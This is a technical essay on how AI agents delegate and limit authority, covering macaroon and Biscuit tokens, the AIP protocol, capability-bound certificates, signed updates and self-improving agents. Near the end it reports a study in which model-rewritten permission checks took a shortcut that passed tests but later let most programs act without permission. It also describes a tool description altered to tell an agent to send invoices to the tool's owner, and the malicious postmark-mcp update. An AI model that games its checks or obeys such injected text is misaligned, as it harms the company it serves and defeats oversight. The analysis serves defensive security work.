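A caveat can also require confirmation from a third party. The company may want payments to go through only while Maria, the accounts manager, is signed in, which the bank cannot see. The purchasing agent picks a random key r and adds a caveat containing two encrypted copies of it. The company's sign-in server can decrypt one copy, which comes with the condition about Maria. The bank can decrypt the other because the agent encrypted it with the macaroon's current signature, which the bank can recompute. Before paying, the helper takes the first copy to the sign-in server. If Maria is signed in, the server returns a macaroon made with r, perhaps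 valid for a minute, and the bank checks it with its own copy of r. The bank and the sign-in server never need to contact each other. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) analyzes these constructions formally and proves that the encryption in this step must also detect tampering.

Caveats of this kind bring back some dependence on a central server, because the helper cannot pay while the sign-in server is down. But the company can choose which actions justify this dependence.

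### Biscuit: checking a token without the secret key

The bank can check a macaroon only by recomputing it from K, and anyone who has K can also make a new macaroon with no caveats. If ten of the bank's services accept the token, all ten need the key, and a break-in at any of them lets the intruder forge tokens for the others. Sharing K with a different company would be worse. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this limit for speed and sketched a slower public-key version. A chain of agents that crosses several organisations needs something like that version, because the services at the far end must check tokens without being able to create them.

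Biscuit is a token format that works this way. According to its specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, a token is a series of blocks, each with its own signature:

1. The company writes Block 0, which contains the rights it is granting. It generates a fresh key pair and signs the block, together with the fresh public key, using its own long-term private key. The token contains the block, the signature and the fresh private key.
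2. The purchasing agent writes Block 1, generates another pair, and signs the new block and new public key with the private key it found in the token. It then replaces that private key with the newest one and passes the token on.
3. The bank checks Block 0 with the company's public key, and Block 1 with the public key in Block 0. Finally, it checks that the private key in the token matches the last public key.

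If a helper cuts off Block 1, the remaining token won't work without the private key from step 1, which the purchasing agent removed. The bank needs only the company's public key to check the token, and that key can't be used to forge one. A holder can also seal a token by signing the last block and leaving out the private key, so that nobody can add more blocks.

With macaroons, each service decides how to write a caveat. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that Biscuit's designers found this hard on users, so they gave the format a small logic language based on Datalog. A block can contain facts (this token may read file 1) and checks (the time must be before noon). Every check in every block must succeed.

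By default, holders can't give themselves more access by adding facts to a token. When the service decides whether to allow a request, it considers only the facts in Block 0 and those it supplied itself. A helper could add the fact that it may read file 2, but the addition would have no effect.

### AIP: authority, delegation and completion blocks

The Agent Identity Protocol (*AIP*; Prakash, March 2026) establishes three things that a Biscuit token doesn't: who its holders are, how agents should send it to each other, and what came of the work. AIP uses Biscuit for chains of agents and a simpler signed token for a single agent calling a single tool.

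The first block in an AIP chain is the authority block. The person or system that starts the chain signs this block, which sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum depth (the number of delegations allowed, three by default). Each agent that passes the work on adds a delegation block with its own name, the next agent's name, the narrower limits and the purpose of the delegation, which cannot be blank. When the work is done, the last agent may add a completion block with a hash of the result and the cost.

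An auditor can therefore use the token alone to trace a payment to the person who authorised it. The completion block is weaker evidence than the other blocks, because the agent that did the work also writes the report on it. AIP lets the delegating agent or an outside party check the result and add a signature, but doesn't require this. An agent can also satisfy the rule about purposes with an uninformative entry such as "task".

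### A grant of 100, narrowed to 20

At 12:00 the company lets the purchasing agent read invoices and pay up to 100 for one hour, with at most two delegations. At 12:05 the purchasing agent gives a payment helper a limit of 20 for ten minutes. In simplified form, the helper's token looks like this:

```
Block 0 (authority), signed by the company
  rights:   read invoices, pay suppliers
  checks:   amount <= 100
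            time <= 13:00
            delegations <= 2

Block 1 (delegation), added by the purchasing agent
  from:     purchasing-agent
  to:       payment-helper
  purpose:  "pay the invoice for printer paper"
  checks:   amount <= 20
            time <= 12:15
```

At 12:08 the helper sends the bank an order for 50, perhaps because a doctored invoice has misled it. The bank finds both signatures valid, then fills in the amount (50), the time (12:08) and the number of delegations (one). All three checks in Block 0 succeed, and so does the time check in Block 1. But Block 1 also limits the amount to 20, so verification fails and the bank refuses the payment.

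The helper can't loosen these limits with the token it holds. If it adds a Block 2 with a limit of 50, the limit of 20 still applies. If it changes the 20 in Block 1, the signature no longer matches. If it deletes Block 1, it lacks the private key that Block 0 then requires. It can delegate once more, within the same limits or tighter ones, but a third delegation would exceed the depth limit. The depth limit counts blocks, so it doesn't prevent a helper from handing its own token to another program.

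The example works only if the bank compares the limit with the actual payment order. Prakash describes AIP's verifier as checking only that the declared budget isn't negative, so the bank's own software would have to make the comparison. AIP doesn't add up spending either. The helper could send five orders for 20 each and pass every time, and the purchasing agent could give each of several helpers the whole budget. Prakash leaves tracking totals to the system that runs the agents.

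### AIP's size, speed and attack tests

Prakash wrote AIP in Python and Rust and measured both on one computer. A chained token with only an authority block took 444 bytes in Python and 520 in Rust. With five delegations it grew to 2,196 and 2,448 bytes, and checking it took 0.45 and 0.75 milliseconds. In a test where one agent delegated to another and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, narrowing and checking the token took 2.35 milliseconds out of 2.75 seconds, or less than 0.1%.

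That last test had only ten runs and didn't use a real network. The result is still believable, since signatures are checked locally and network distance doesn't affect how long that takes. But SAGA was also fast enough for agents, so the stronger argument for these tokens is probably that agents can keep delegating when the issuer is down.

In the security tests, Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each against AIP, ordinary signed tokens in JSON Web Token (JWT) format, and a system with no signatures. The unsigned system stopped none of the attacks.

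| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the delegated scope | rejected | rejected |
| Delegating beyond the maximum depth | rejected | accepted |
| Presenting an expired token | rejected | rejected |
| Checking a token against the wrong key | rejected | rejected |
| Delegating with a blank purpose | rejected | accepted |
| Altering the token | rejected | rejected |

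AIP rejected all 600 attempts, but these amount to little more than six tests, because software of this sort normally gives the same answer to the same attack every time. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that ordinary signed tokens don't have. The tests show that the code enforces its own rules. They don't cover an agent that misuses permissions it holds, which Prakash places outside the protocol's protection, and they don't compare AIP with an OAuth issuer that narrows tokens properly.

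### DeepMind's delegation tokens and the 2026 drafts

Google DeepMind researchers made a similar proposal a month before AIP. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests Delegation Capability Tokens built on macaroons or Biscuit. In the paper's example, an agent with access to a Google Drive server wants help with one project. It wraps its credentials in a token that only allows reading the folder "Project X". The helper can add further limits before passing the token on. The researchers offer this as an illustration and did not build it. They also say the owner should manage access to the folder directly, as well as through the token.

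That second layer matters because agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, the protocol gives a caller full use of a tool or none, with no built-in way to allow only reading. A read-only token therefore has no effect unless someone writes code on the Drive server to enforce the limit.

Tomašev and colleagues also ask whom an agent should be allowed to choose as a helper, which narrowing doesn't settle. An agent may be good at paying invoices but a poor judge of other agents, so the researchers would control separately which permissions it may pass on, and might have an outside party approve the transfer. For long chains, they suggest set points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. This seems more useful than a limit on chain length alone, since the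 third delegation isn't necessarily riskier than the first.

Cryptography also cannot make an agent choose tight limits. It stops authority from growing, but a careless purchasing agent can still give its helper the full 100. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which picks permissions by matching them to the meaning of the task, then uses macaroons to keep later agents within them. If the matching grants too much, the macaroons still allow later agents to receive the excess permissions.

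Three drafts submitted to the IETF in 2026 would let OAuth token holders narrow their own tokens. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) defines tokens that list the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to them. A holder can derive a token with equal or narrower authority while offline. In *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the issuer ties the first token to the agent's key, and the agent uses that key to sign a narrower token tied to a helper's key. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) reuses OAuth's existing structured permission requests and proof-of-possession methods, and adds rules for checking offline that limits on scope, depth and expiry only tighten.

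All three are individual submissions, which anyone can make. Li and colleagues' design shows that a company can combine the two views. A central issuer can check the agent and sign the first token, and the agents can then narrow it themselves. The company keeps its register but can no longer see or refuse each later delegation.

### Comparing scopes across organisations

A central issuer needs a rule for comparing scopes such as "any supplier, up to 60 euros" and "one supplier, up to 500 euros". With Macaroons and Biscuit, nobody has to decide which scope is wider, because the bank tests the order against both limits. Together, they allow the holder to pay that one supplier up to 60 euros.

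*Agent Delegation Chain* instead has the verifier confirm that each link's authority lies within that of the previous link. A helper can then read its permissions from the last link, and a mistake is detected as soon as someone checks the chain. But the verifier needs a way to compare scopes. One scope lies within another if the second allows every request that the first allows. A program can compare amounts, dates and lists of tools field by field, but no algorithm can decide every case when conditions are written in unrestricted Datalog. Prakash recommends a profile with just four kinds of limit (tools, budget, depth and expiry), which are easy to compare but cannot express much.

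Both approaches still need the two sides to agree on what their terms mean. If the purchasing agent adds the caveat "cost centre = 14" and the bank's system doesn't recognise cost centres, the bank must refuse the request, which is safe but useless. Birgisson and colleagues expected systems to share a library of common caveats, such as expiry times and network addresses, and to leave the rest, including most of what a purchasing agent needs, to each service.

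A limit is more dangerous when two organisations understand it differently than when one of them doesn't understand it at all. Suppose the company limits a token to "recipient = accountant", meaning that only the accountant may receive the invoices. The supplier's service may apply this as a rule about who can request the invoices, and let the accountant's agent forward them to anyone. The token's signature does not prevent this, because it protects only the limit's wording. Zhou and Zhang argue that a limit on disclosure has to keep its meaning through every agent and tool that handles the data.

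A token can also allow too much because it lacks a caveat. Birgisson and colleagues describe a storage service that starts out read-only and later adds a delete command. Old macaroons may have no caveat about operations, since reading was once the only one, and would now allow deletion. The researchers advise refusing the new command unless a newer token allows it. Biscuit makes this easier because its first block can list what the holder may do, and a service can refuse everything else.

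Supporters can fairly say that central issuers need a shared vocabulary too. Otsuka and colleagues found no mapping between OAuth scopes and what agents can do, and they report that commercial products use incompatible credential formats and delegation rules, so the problem doesn't favour either side much. A central issuer does have the advantage of keeping its translations in one place, where it can correct them. Once agents have passed a token on, its wording is fixed until it expires.

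### Longer tokens, more keys and little use

Chained tokens grow with every delegation, but not by enough to matter in most systems. AIP lets an agent send a reference in place of a token larger than 4 kilobytes. Based on the Rust measurements, a token would reach that size after about nine delegations, well beyond AIP's default limit of three. A service that receives a reference has to fetch the token, which loses part of the benefit of working offline.

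Key management is a bigger worry. Macaroons and plain Biscuits are bearer tokens, and a Biscuit also contains the private key needed to extend it. A thief who copies the helper's token from a log can keep sending orders of up to 20 until 12:15, because the token doesn't limit the total. AIP names the helper in the delegation block, but Prakash concedes that the token alone doesn't prevent replay before it expires. Tying each token to its holder's key, as Li and colleagues propose, would stop the thief, but then every helper has a private key to protect. AIP makes this manageable for short-lived helpers by giving each a new key pair and a token that expires within minutes. The computing time that led Birgisson and colleagues to avoid public keys is also largely no longer a problem. AIP's whole delegation step took about half a millisecond on average, compared with 54 milliseconds to generate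 one RSA key pair on Birgisson and colleagues' older server.

The bank must still find out which public key belongs to the company. For long-lived agents, AIP puts the organisation's domain in the agent's name and the public key in a signed file on that domain's website. If an attacker takes over the site, Prakash expects the signature on the file to expose the forgery. This seems right only if the bank already knows the real key, because a bank visiting for the first time would find the attacker's key and a valid signature made with it. Holder narrowing lets holders delegate without contacting an issuer each time, but somebody must still vouch for the key behind the first link.

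The weakest part of the case is the lack of practical experience with agents. Macaroons are more than a decade old, but Madden (2024) still listed the lack of a standard and a reference library that few people like among the reasons not to use them. Biscuit is better supported. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit* page shows a major release in June 2025 and versions in five programming languages. But Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of several delegations, and Prakash has not run AIP in a live system with real users. The cryptography is sound and fast, so the remaining gaps are mostly an agreed vocabulary and services that enforce the limits, and a better token format would provide neither.

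Like an ordinary token, an AIP token doesn't have to describe the agent that holds it. If the payment helper's operator gives the helper a new model and new instructions at 12:10, the helper's key stays the same, and the bank will keep accepting the token until 12:15.

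## The case for cancelling credentials whenever the agent changes

Some engineers think the payment helper's token should stop working at 12:10, as soon as the helper's model and instructions change. Before the company let its agent pay suppliers, it looked at a particular model with particular instructions and tools, and perhaps tried that combination on a few hundred old invoices. It doesn't know how a different combination would behave. On this view, the grant covers only the configuration the company approved, so somebody has to decide again when the configuration changes.

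*Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, from March 2026, contains the most detailed design of this kind. Ziling Zhou of Genupixel Technology wrote the paper and built and tested the system it describes. Zhou's main example is an agent with credentials for writing code and running unit tests. The agent adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its name and key don't change, so every service still accepts its credentials, even though nobody approved it to browse the web.

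### What a capability-bound certificate contains

Zhou extends X.509, the certificate format that websites use to prove their identity. As well as a name, a public key, and start and end dates, the agent's certificate contains the provider, name and version of its model, a set of limits, and a manifest of its tools. Each tool has an entry with an identifier, a version, a hash and a list of permissions. Software sorts the entries, writes them in a fixed format and computes one hash of the whole list:

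H = SHA-256(entry₁, entry₂, …, entryₙ)

The sorting ensures that the same tools always produce the same hash. If the agent gains or loses a tool, or a tool's code changes, the hash no longer matches the one in the certificate. The agent then loses access until an authorised person or organisation signs a new certificate.

For an open-source tool, the entry contains a hash of the source code. The company can't see a closed tool's code, so the entry contains a hash of the tool's public description, which consists of its name, version, and input and output formats.

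The manifest leaves out the agent's memory, and the certificate has no field for the agent's standing instructions. Zhou separates what an agent can do, which changes rarely and should need approval, from the conversations, memories and user requests that affect what it chooses to do. But the purchasing agent's certificate would stay valid even if the company replaced "check every invoice against an order" with "pay anything under 50 units". This is odd for a view based on what the company approved. Adding a hash of the instructions to the certificate, which already holds a hash of the tools, would easily fix it.

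### Four checks, and limits that only tighten

Suppose the purchasing agent asks for the credential that opens the company's bank account. The verifier makes four checks and refuses the request if any of them fails:

1. It follows the certificates from the agent up to an issuer it trusts. It checks every signature, and checks that each certificate's limits are no looser than those of the one above.
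2. It computes the hash of the agent's current tools and compares it with the hash in the certificate.
3. It compares the sensitivity of the requested credential with the highest level that the certificate allows.
4. It checks whether anyone has revoked the certificate.

The limits cover the sensitivity of the credentials an agent may use, the models it may run, its request rate, and how many further levels of delegation it may create. A sub-agent's sensitivity level and request rate can't exceed its parent's, and it may run only models its parent may run. It must also be allowed fewer further levels of delegation than its parent. If the purchasing agent may create two more levels, its invoice checker may create at most one, and the checker's helper may create none. Agents can certify other agents, but not people or organisations.

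As with AIP's tokens, the limits apply to each agent separately, so two sub-agents can each receive their parent's full rate of requests.

The second check also reveals all of the agent's tools to the verifier, and a company may not want its suppliers to see them. Zhou proposes using BBS+ signatures instead, which let an agent prove selected facts about a signed list without disclosing the rest. The agent could prove that its tools match a valid certificate without naming them. Checking such a proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 140 times as long as checking the ordinary certificate.

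### Speed and attack tests

The ordinary check took about 97 microseconds on a computer with an Apple M2 chip. Signatures took most of that time, at about 33 microseconds each, and hashing a list of ten tools took five microseconds. Zhou also ran a group of five research agents that used Anthropic's Claude models. All the controls together, including a signed log of every interaction, added about 10 milliseconds to a job that took about a minute. In 90 runs without an attack, the system raised no false alarms.

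Zhou then tried seven attacks on these agents, and the system detected all of them. The certificate checks caught five:

- an agent used a tool that was missing from its manifest
- an agent ran a different model from the one in its certificate
- a sub-agent had no valid chain of certificates
- someone had altered a tool's code
- an agent delegated further than its limit allowed

The signed log exposed a sixth attack, in which someone changed a past record. In the seventh, an agent with a valid certificate returned an attacker's text instead of its model's answer. Zhou caught this by rerunning the model on the same input. Neither OAuth 2.1 nor ordinary logging detected any of the seven attacks.

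Each of the five attacks breaks a rule that the certificates include and OAuth lacks, so that comparison gives little evidence of how the certificates would do against an inventive attacker. It does show that a company relying on OAuth alone gets no warning when an agent gains a tool. Prompt injection remains a problem with both systems. Zhou's log can help investigators find where the hostile text came in, but it doesn't stop the agent from acting on it.

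The second check also depends on who supplies the list of tools, because a compromised agent could present the approved list while using other tools. In Zhou's demonstration, a proxy between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and can refuse any tool that isn't in the manifest. Without this complete mediation, the hash gives much less assurance. The proxy still doesn't intercept what the agent does with code that it runs on its own machine.

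### Signed updates

When a change cancels the purchasing agent's certificate, someone at the company must decide whether to approve the new version. They first need to know that it comes from the developer. Developers have long signed their software to prove this, but a single signing key is a weak point. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) found that the update systems of the time had little or no defence against key theft, and that such thefts had put millions of machines at risk.

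Their work led to The Update Framework, which divides the signing among four roles with separate keys. Uptane, a related standard for updating the software in cars, defines them in much the same way:

| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, including replacements |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files to install |
| Snapshot | A statement of which releases belong together |
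| Timestamp | A statement of whether anything new is available |

To look for an update, the purchasing agent's machine first downloads the timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot. The snapshot identifies the current targets file, and the machine compares the agent's new files with the hashes in that targets file. At each step, the machine checks the signatures, expiry date and version number.

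According to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, signed metadata always includes an expiry date. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the download server could hide a security fix indefinitely by continuing to send last month's genuine files. Because the old timestamp file soon expires, the machine can detect that something is wrong.

The version numbers prevent a rollback attack, in which the attacker replaces signed software with an older signed version that has a known flaw. *Mercury* (2017) explains that this is easy to prevent for software already on the machine, which can refuse anything older than what it has. It is harder for software the user has never installed, because the machine has no installed version to compare it with. Agents that look for new tools as they work often face this problem. The snapshot covers the whole repository, so a machine that has kept the last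 snapshot can detect an outdated version of a tool it has never used.

Attackers can also try the reverse, a fast-forward attack, in which they push the version numbers so high that every genuine update looks old. The Update Framework lists this among the attacks an update system must resist. The ban on older versions also applies to honest users, so if the company wants last month's agent back, the developer has to re-release the old files under a higher number.

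A role can have several keys and require signatures from, say, two out of three, so that one stolen key isn't enough to sign for the role. Replacing the root keys takes particular care because every other key depends on them. FINOS's *Tool release metadata*, the rules of a current open-source project, requires a new root file to have a version number exactly one higher than the last, with enough signatures from the old keys and enough from the new ones. A machine that has been off for a year applies the replacements it missed one at a time.

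### Build records and signed models

These signatures show that the developer released a file, but not how the developer made it. Someone who breaks into the build server can add code that was not in the reviewed source. The developer then signs the altered program without noticing, and users install it.

In-toto, a system from 2019, uses signed records to make the steps of a software build checkable. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, such as writing, testing and packaging the code, and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with hashes of the files that went in and came out. The person installing the software can then check that the files didn't change between steps and that someone authorized by the plan signed for each step.

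Model files can also be signed. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, hashes all the files in a model and signs the list. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) also describes AIBoMGen, which produces a signed inventory of the datasets and computing environment during training. A company that runs a model itself can use these signatures to check that it has the files the developer published. A signature is not evidence that the model is safe, because a developer who trained it on poisoned data would sign it in the same way. The many companies that use a model over the internet can't make this check because they never receive its files.

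### A genuine update that stole email

In September 2025, the usual publisher of postmark-mcp released an update that made the tool harmful. Agents used postmark-mcp to send email through a service called Postmark, and developers could download it from npm, a public collection of software packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, reported that 15 versions had worked properly before version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied every email to an address belonging to the package's developer. The emails could include password resets and invoices.

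Koi's account has become a standard warning about agents' tools, but parts of it need correcting. According to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, the first version appeared on 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, on 17 September, so the clean versions lasted about two days, not the months over which Koi says developers came to trust the tool. Koi acknowledges that its figure of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess, based on assuming that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use. Koi also sells software for screening such packages.

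The clean and harmful versions came from the same publisher, so a check of the publisher's signature would have passed both. The four signing roles would not have helped either, because nobody had stolen a key, and a build record would have shown the right person making the package in the normal way. A signature proves only that the holder of a certain key published something, and users had not checked whether that key belonged to Postmark. That check would have exposed the package on its first day, since Postmark says that it had never published such a tool on npm and that the developer was impersonating it.

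This case supports cancelling credentials when the agent changes. A certificate containing a hash of the tool's source code would have stopped matching at version 1.0.16, and the agent would have lost its access before it sent an email through the new version. Snyk found only one notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, the blind copy to an outside address, and a reviewer who compared the two would probably have noticed it. But the same reviewer would already have had many harmless updates to approve, because the package went from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 within three days.

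A company can also keep its own signature separate from the publisher's. In *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), an agent's developer can issue a certificate listing the tools and files the agent may use, or the organisation that runs the agent can inspect the agent and sign a certificate itself. The organisation's signature would mean that someone there had looked at that version of the agent.

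### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A tool can change an agent's behaviour without any change to the agent's code. Under the Model Context Protocol, each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the model uses to decide when and how to call the tool. The tool's server can send a different description the next time the agent connects. Suppose the company approves a tool for looking up suppliers, and its description later gains a sentence telling the agent to include the full invoice with each request "for validation". The purchasing agent may comply and send the invoices to the tool's owner.

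*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* explains that ETDI, a proposed extension to the protocol, requires a tool's provider to sign each definition and forbids changes to a version after its release. The agent's software can then treat a new description as a new version that needs approval. Zhou's own hash for closed tools covers the name, the version and the format of inputs and outputs. Implementers should also include the wording of the description in the hash, because the model follows that wording.

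### Consent that lapses and a record of what changed

*Anumati* (2026), by the independent researcher Ravi Kiran Kadaboina, applies the idea to the terms of the services that agents use. For example, a data service might forbid its users to combine records from different sessions. An agent accepts this rule on its principal's behalf, and its operator then replaces its model with one that interprets "combine" differently. Kadaboina argues that the earlier acceptance no longer means much, because the system that interpreted the rule no longer exists.

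The agent must therefore consent again when the service changes its terms, when the agent's configuration changes, or when the agent starts acting for a different person. To detect configuration changes, the consent record includes a hash of the agent's model name, tool list and reasoning settings, including its standing instructions. The hash covers more than Zhou's certificate does. The service chooses which changes on either side end the consent, so a bank might require new consent after any of them, and a weather service only after changes to its own terms.

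Kadaboina tested the rules with a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events up to a set size. The checker found no case in which an agent used the service after its configuration had changed and before it had consented again. The test covered up to three versions of the terms and two changes to the agent. It also assumed that the agent's side, which computes the hash, reports it honestly. Kadaboina acknowledges that the service cannot check the hash.

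A hash shows that something changed, but not what. AgentRiskBOM is a human-readable record that lists an agent's tools and their permissions, how independently it acts, what its credentials allow, whether it keeps a lasting memory, which actions need a person's approval, and what it logs. The company saves a new copy with each version of the agent, and software compares the copies. A reviewer might then learn that the purchasing agent can now delete files and that somebody has switched off its payment log.

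Dutta and Moharir wrote such records for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software found all 33 and classified each correctly, as one would expect from a comparison of two structured files. The test didn't check whether the files match the agents. If nobody records a new tool, the software can't detect it. The postmark-mcp update would probably have left most of the record unchanged, because the tool still did what its description said while also doing something else.

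### What a matching hash can miss

The most serious weakness of Zhou's scheme is that it excludes memory. Zhang and Zhang's coding agent would keep its certificate even after storing an untrusted tool's output as a general rule. The exclusion is practical, because an agent that makes a note after every job would otherwise need a new certificate each time. It can also be defended in principle, because a note can't give the purchasing agent a new tool. Whatever the agent remembers, it can still only read invoices and pay suppliers.

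The argument works fairly well for narrow tools, though a false note about which supplier to pay can still cost the company money. It fails for general tools. Zhou concedes that a manifest that includes the ability to run code doesn't specify what code the agent will run. Such an agent can write a program that does the work of an unapproved tool without changing its manifest. A company could hash the part of the memory that works as standing instructions, but not the daily work record. However, both parts are text that the model reads, and it may be hard to separate them.

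Closed tools pose a smaller version of the same problem, because their owners can change the code without changing the description. The postmark-mcp code was public, but the case shows how little a description can reveal. In the copy of version 1.0.18 that Snyk published, the server still reports its version to agents as 1.0.0. A hash of the name, version and inputs that the server reported would have been the same before and after the theft began.

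Hosted models can also change unseen. Zhou's certificate identifies the model by provider, name and version, so it stays valid if the provider alters the model behind that name. Zhou's tests covered an easier case, in which the certificate listed Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent was using Claude Haiku 4.5. Special hardware can prove which code a machine is running, but Zhou notes that most hosted models don't offer it. The remaining option is to compare the model's answers with earlier ones, which is monitoring rather than a check of the configuration.

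### How many approvals can people give?

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 new certificates a year, and calls the overhead negligible because each takes less than 100 microseconds to process. The estimate omits the time people spend reviewing updates. At ten minutes per update, one agent would take up about 87 hours of review a year. Reviewers under pressure will spend less. Kadaboina once built a system that made a consumer company's users accept each new version of its terms, and recalls that the median user spent under four seconds on the screen. The data is unpublished, and employees reviewing an agent may take more care than customers accepting terms. If reviewers did spend only four seconds on each update, all 520 approvals would take 35 minutes and provide very little assurance.

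To reduce the number of approvals, Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and entries that accept a range of versions, such as any release of a search tool from 2.0 up to 3.0. Such a range saves work only by accepting new code, which defeats most of the certificate's purpose. For example, an entry for postmark-mcp that accepted every version from 1.0 up to 2.0 would have allowed the email theft.

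A better approach might be to have software approve routine changes and send the serious ones to a person. Software can easily flag a new payment tool and approve a corrected spelling, but the cases in between are harder. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents for risk with two different formulas. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas agreed on which of five risk categories an agent belonged in only 46% of the time. A company that involved a person only above a certain level of risk would therefore get quite different results depending on the formula. Software that looked for wider permissions would also have approved the postmark-mcp update, which requested none.

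Cancelling credentials immediately can also leave work half done. If a tool changes while the purchasing agent is halfway through the week's payments, some suppliers will have been paid and others will be left waiting. Kadaboina raises the possibility of a grace period in which the agent finishes the work it has started but takes on nothing new. This would suit a minor update, but after a change like the one to postmark-mcp, it would allow more emails to be stolen. The company can't tell which kind of change it has until someone examines it.

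How disruptive this rule is depends on how often the agent changes. If the purchasing agent gets a new model and a few new tools every three months, the company has time to stop it, test the new version on old invoices and sign a new certificate. An agent that writes its own skills may change several times in an afternoon, and its owner would have to leave it idle for much of the day or approve changes without reading them.

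## The case for letting agents change under fixed limits

An agent that writes its own skills improves by changing, so a company that freezes it gives up that improvement. Zhang and Zhang propose fixing the limits on what the agent can do to the outside world and letting it change within them. The user sets these limits, and nothing the agent learns or achieves can widen them.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

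The Darwin Gödel Machine gives an idea of how much an agent can gain this way. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, named their system after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. In practice nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI agent, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and repeats three steps:

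1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and puts it in the archive, provided that it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real Python projects, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout each experiment, so all the improvement came from the code around it. For example, the system learned to edit single passages instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

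The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. If every version had needed its own capability-bound certificate, a reviewer would have had to approve one roughly every four hours, day and night. Approving only versions that scored better than their parents would also have blocked the best agent, because its line of descent included two drops in performance.

A weakness of this argument is that no version held a real grant. The agents ran in isolated environments, and a company could also test versions in isolation and certify only the winner. The case is stronger for agents that change during a job. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a software problem. A company can't approve those tools in advance because they don't exist until the agent needs them.

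### The effect ceiling and the transition envelope

In Zhang and Zhang's scheme, a grant has three parts, which the user sets at the start. The effect ceiling, B, is the largest set of effects the grant can ever allow. The active authority, P, is the part of B that the agent may use at the moment, and the grant fixes only its starting value. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change the agent can go through without losing the grant. A monitor, a program outside the agent's control, enforces all three.

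Suppose the ceiling for the purchasing agent contains reading invoices, paying approved suppliers and emailing approved suppliers. At first, only reading and paying are active. After a month, the agent has learned that a short email settles most disputes, and it has also found an outside service that analyses invoices. Its software now proposes an active authority that includes emailing suppliers and uploading invoices to the service. The monitor calculates

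P = P(proposed) ∩ B

which keeps only the effects that are also in the ceiling. Emailing can become active if the agent meets a condition in the grant, such as a month without errors. Uploading can't, whatever the agent has achieved, unless the company issues a new grant. The agent can always give up authority without meeting any condition.

The monitor separately checks changes to the agent against the transition envelope. The company might accept changes to the agent's memory and new versions of its current tools, but not a model from a different provider. If someone switches the provider, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is only reading an invoice. The company may not want the changed agent working for it, even though the ceiling limits the damage it can do.

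The envelope makes the scheme flexible because each company can choose which changes to allow. The options range from allowing none, which is close to the strict rule of cancelling credentials whenever the agent changes, to allowing every change and relying entirely on the ceiling.

### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes a monitor should watch for into six classes, which can overlap. The examples here are for the purchasing agent:

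| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction or skill | Examine the agent again, and continue only if the envelope allows the change |
| Capability | A new tool or password, or new code in an old tool | Work out what the agent can now do, then narrow its authority or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent | Give the sub-agent less authority and tie it to its part of the job |
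| Task phase | The agent moves from drafting payments to sending them | Use different permissions for each phase |
| Trust context | Text from a supplier's email becomes a lasting memory | Record where the text came from, and review it before major actions |
| Enforcement | Someone weakens the approval rule or switches off a log | Stop, and accept such changes only from outside the agent |

A list of tools and hashes can miss several of these changes. When an agent moves from drafting messages to sending them, its files stay the same, but its mistakes become much harder to undo. The trust-context class also covers memory, which Zhou's certificates leave out.

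An approval can go stale because the rules around an agent have changed. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having language models rewrite small programs that check for permission before acting, to make them more efficient. One shortcut was to remember the answer and check again only when the token's version number changed. This passed all the tests. The researchers then introduced rules under which permission could end without any change to that number. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten, 22 now acted without permission. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to miss work they were allowed to do, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. The original programs, which checked every time, all remained correct too.

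The researchers repeated the test 48 times with parts of two existing self-improvement systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the system chose programs by their old test scores, it kept an unsafe one in 22 of the 48 runs, although the archive contained a correct one each time. When it retested the programs under the current rules, it chose one that passed in every run. New combinations of events still exposed unsafe behaviour in six of the 48 runs, because retesting can only catch problems that the tests cover.

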